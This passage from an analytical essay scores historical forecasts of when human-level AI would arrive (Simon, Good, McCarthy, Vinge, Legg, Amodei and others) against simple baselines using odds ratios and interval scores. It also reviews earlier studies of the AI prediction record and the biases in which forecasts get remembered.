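Even this result depends on the fitted curves. The probability box establishes only that Simon left at most 10% for the years after 1980, and the baseline of 1960 left 5.7% for the years after 2026. If Simon's last 10% was his chance that such machines would never come, no arrival by the end of 2026 would favour him over the baseline by 1.75 to 1. He probably didn't mean that, but his wording allows it. Good's forecast would lose to the baseline of 1970 by at least 2 to 1 whatever its shape, because it left at most 10% for the years after 2004 and the baseline left 20% for the years after 2026.

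The largest number in the table, Amodei's odds against 2050, has the same weakness. It comes entirely from the thin tail of a lognormal curve, and he never said how the last 5% of his probability was spread. If that 5% followed the baseline's shape after 2030, the odds against him would be 18 to 1.

The results depend most on when AI arrives. If it arrives at the end of 2026, Legg's forecast is the best of those made before 2020, with odds of 6.3 to 1 in its favour. If it arrives in 2050, the odds are 14 to 1 against Legg's forecast. The odds for Vinge's forecast also reverse, from 2.2 to 1 in favour to 3.4 to 1 against.

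The results also depend on whether the interval score is computed in years or in logarithms. Arrival in 2050 would fall outside the ranges of Vinge, Legg, Bengio, Hinton and Amodei, yet all five would beat the baseline on the score in years, because the baseline's 80% range is hundreds of years wide and a 20-year miss adds less to the score than that width does. In logarithms, four of the five lose to the baseline and Hinton ties with it. For arrival in 2026, the score in years also ranks Good ahead of McCarthy, 240 to 495 (lower is better), although Good's range ended 22 years too early and McCarthy's contained the date.

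The censored interval score and the logarithmic score also disagree about Vinge and Legg. If AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, Vinge's censored interval score is 21 against the baseline's 29, and Legg's is 7 against 11, where lower is better. They do better than the baseline because their ranges start later. The logarithmic score penalizes them for all the probability they put on the years before 2027.

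Bengio and Hinton named identical dates, so their rows differ only in coverage. If transformative AI arrived in 2026, the odds would be 12 to 1 against at 95% coverage, a serious miss, but 1.5 to 1 in favour at the assumed 80%. The 80% for Hinton is a guess based on his lower confidence, so the gap is not evidence of a difference in skill. It does show what Bengio risked by stating a high coverage, and that Hinton's vaguer phrasing lets an analyst choose a coverage that scores him more leniently.

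A slower baseline, based on Tom Davidson's model, reverses McCarthy's result. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that the model, which Open Philanthropy published, assumes we know almost nothing about AI development. A simplified version that starts with a yearly chance of about 1 in 250 in 1956 reproduces Davidson's 20% by 2100. If AI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the odds shift from 2.1 to 1 in McCarthy's favour to 1.7 to 1 against him, because in 1972 the slower baseline left 83% for years after 2026 and his fitted curve left 48%. Legg's advantage if AI arrives in 2026 rises from 6.3 to 23, while Simon and Good still lose to the baseline.

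### Width or knowledge

McCarthy's statement is the only one that contains both dates, and it beats the first baseline on the logarithmic score under all three assumptions. The margins are small because his range is so wide. Arrival in 2026 would favour him by only 1.3 to 1, even though that year is close to the median of his fitted curve and so almost the best case for it.

McCarthy knew a great deal about AI, but his score isn't evidence of that, because someone who knew nothing about AI could have scored about as well by repeating his words. Suppose such a person had said "five to 500 years" on other dates, and AI arrives at the end of 2026. The range would lose to the baseline by 1.15 to 1 if said in 1993, tie if said in 2009, and win by 1.6 to 1 if said in 2023. McCarthy's 1.3 falls in the middle of these results.

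The respondents to Michie's poll had better grounds for their forecasts than McCarthy did. The poll dates from about the same time as his notes, so the two can be compared directly. Arrival at the end of 2026 would favour the poll by 1.5 to 1, and arrival in 2050 would favour it by 1.4 to 1. No arrival would favour McCarthy by 1.2 to 1. The respondents' answers were centred on about 40 years and spread over a range about a third as wide as McCarthy's. The questionnaire's design may partly explain this. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes that there seem to have been only five possible answers, so people who would have said 35 years may have rounded up to 50.

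Legg's forecast is the most likely to reflect knowledge rather than luck, because it was fairly narrow and he gave reasons that people could check. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach about 10^18 operations a second by 2020 and thought the remaining problem was finding the right algorithms. Frontier was the first machine to pass that speed on the standard benchmark, in 2022, so he was roughly right about the hardware. He also guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models good enough to fill the role of the brain's cortex in an AGI, and he singled out deep learning methods that few people outside the field had heard of. This doesn't prove that his date was more than luck, because chance alone would produce about one success among the many people who published dates in those years.

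The best defence of McCarthy's wide range may be his belief that AI was waiting for a stroke of genius. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) distinguishes "grind", meaning progress that follows predictably from work and money, from insight, which nobody can schedule. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory from 1859. They thought its age hinted that a proof was probably not close, and that forecasts of insight need much larger error bars. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped to produce a machine-checked proof in November 2026. A narrow forecast of that date made in 2012 could have been right only by luck, so a very wide range would have been more honest.

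### Earlier studies of the record

Of the 257 AI predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and 34 of those put it 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed clustered in the same way. One popular explanation is that a date about 20 years away is close enough to make the work sound relevant but too far off to embarrass predictors before they retire. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the idea that people expect AI just in time to save their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

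To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single date, taking the midpoint of any range. That rule would turn McCarthy's range into 2224, whereas a midpoint on a logarithmic scale would be 2022. As AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes, Armstrong's rule would also place "within about 100 years" and "in about 100 years" 50 years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and biased entries, which left 65 predictions. It then recorded, where it could, two dates: the latest at which a person implied AI was unlikely and the earliest at which the person implied it was likely. The medians were 2033 and 2037.

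The study's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, was a mistake. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) repeated it in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, reporting that the standard deviation, leaving out dates beyond 2100, was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The analysis had used a column that recorded how people reached their predictions, in which "expert authority" was one of the possible entries. Good, Brooks and three others were therefore counted sometimes as experts and sometimes as non-experts.

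Armstrong then split the predictions into four groups by what people did:

| Group | Share predicting AI in 10–25 years | Share predicting more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, and the people closest to AGI research expect it soonest. But the data are sparse, because AI Impacts counted only 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers among the predictions made since 2000. We also can't tell yet which group is right, since most of the predicted dates haven't passed.

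*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Sotala, 2016) argues that the mistake is no reason to trust expert predictions. They still disagree widely, many have already failed, and psychological research suggests that people rarely become good at a task that gives them no feedback. That seems right, and the second table above supports it, since the two earliest experts did worse than a formula. Armstrong's own forecast was suitably broad, at five to 80 years, with a 90% chance within two centuries.

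Muehlhauser instead examined whether past hype should make people distrust current forecasts. He concluded that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later accounts exaggerate it. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial software, and he found only three published forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. He also warned that 46 of the 65 predictions in the cleaned dataset came from three small circles: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People in the same circle influence each other, so the 65 predictions carry much less information than 65 independent judgements would.

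### Why these quotations survived

The tables include these statements because people remember them, and people remember forecasts for reasons other than accuracy. Simon's is famous because it failed, and McCarthy's because it is funny and can't fail. An average of the rows would therefore not be evidence about experts in general.

Some famous forecasts may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal, according to the histories Muehlhauser consulted. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". An analyst who accepted the quotation would give Minsky a worse score than Simon.

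Cautious people from the same years are quoted much less often. In 1960 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider suggested that people and computers might think together for 15 years before machines could think alone, then added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Muehlhauser notes that most early publications in the field gave no forecast.

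McCarthy's statement changed over time, and each version would receive a slightly different score. The earliest version Muehlhauser could find was from 1977, five years after the notes for DARPA. In it, McCarthy said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". A 1978 article applied his range of five to 500 years to domestic robots. By 1981, Minsky was quoting him as saying "four to 400 years".

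Leaving out a forecast's condition can greatly change its score. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", so 13 to 30 years. Read as an 80% range, this leaves less than a 0.01% chance of no arrival by the end of 2026. But Good said the estimate held only if the work was done within the next 100 years, which he thought was "odds on". If that means 60%, he left 40% for no arrival before 2059, and no arrival by the end of 2026 favours him over the 1959 baseline by about 9 to 1. If AI does arrive at the end of 2026, his 13 to 30 years applies, and the odds are about 80 to 1 against him.

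People with early dates also have more reason to publish. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several explanations, such as that an imminent event seems more worth writing about, and that optimists are more likely to join the field. Comparing public statements with surveys of similar people, AI Impacts estimates that these effects make the median date less than a decade earlier. Michie's poll is consistent with this bias. According to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, its median answer of 50 years was the third longest among eleven surveys, and its respondents were more pessimistic than the six early individuals in the dataset.

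### Different thresholds

Simon's sentence sounds like a forecast of full human-level AI, but Muehlhauser doubts that he meant it that way. In the same passage, Simon expected people in 1980 to keep an advantage at jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, some kinds of unstructured problem solving, and face-to-face service. He argued that this advantage would be economic, because machines would be even better at other things. If the forecast means "machines could do the work, but it would often be cheaper to use people", it is harder to say when it came true, though 1980 is too early on any reading.

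The later statements also refer to different levels of ability. Good and Vinge forecast machines that surpass people, Legg forecast roughly human-level AGI, and Michie's respondents considered an adult human level. Amodei's "geniuses" need Nobel-level ability, which can be read in two ways. A commenter on jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* argued that a forecast of Nobel-level AI by late 2026 or early 2027 covered only tasks that a prizewinner could finish in hours or days, not prizewinning discoveries, which take years.

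If these thresholds are reached at different times, no single column of the second table applies to every forecaster. For example, an analyst might decide at the end of 2026 that Legg's threshold has been reached but Vinge's has not. Legg would then score 6.3 to 1 for and Vinge 3.4 to 1 against, although their forecasts look similar.

In his 2009 post, Legg predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived when it did. Seventeen years later, VentureBeat writes that humanity is not yet in a post-human Singularity but that "the threshold has clearly been crossed". Legg, however, still places even "minimal AGI" in the future. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he defines it as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which includes exceptional achievements such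 as new scientific theories, three to six years later. In November 2026 he raised his probability of minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). His forecasts imply that AGI did not arrive in 2025, the year he had thought most likely.

Legg's new figure can be scored at the end of 2027. The baseline gives minimal AGI only about a 1.5% chance of arriving in the same period. If it arrives in time, the result will favour Legg by about 42 to 1, and if it doesn't, the result will favour the baseline by 2.8 to 1.
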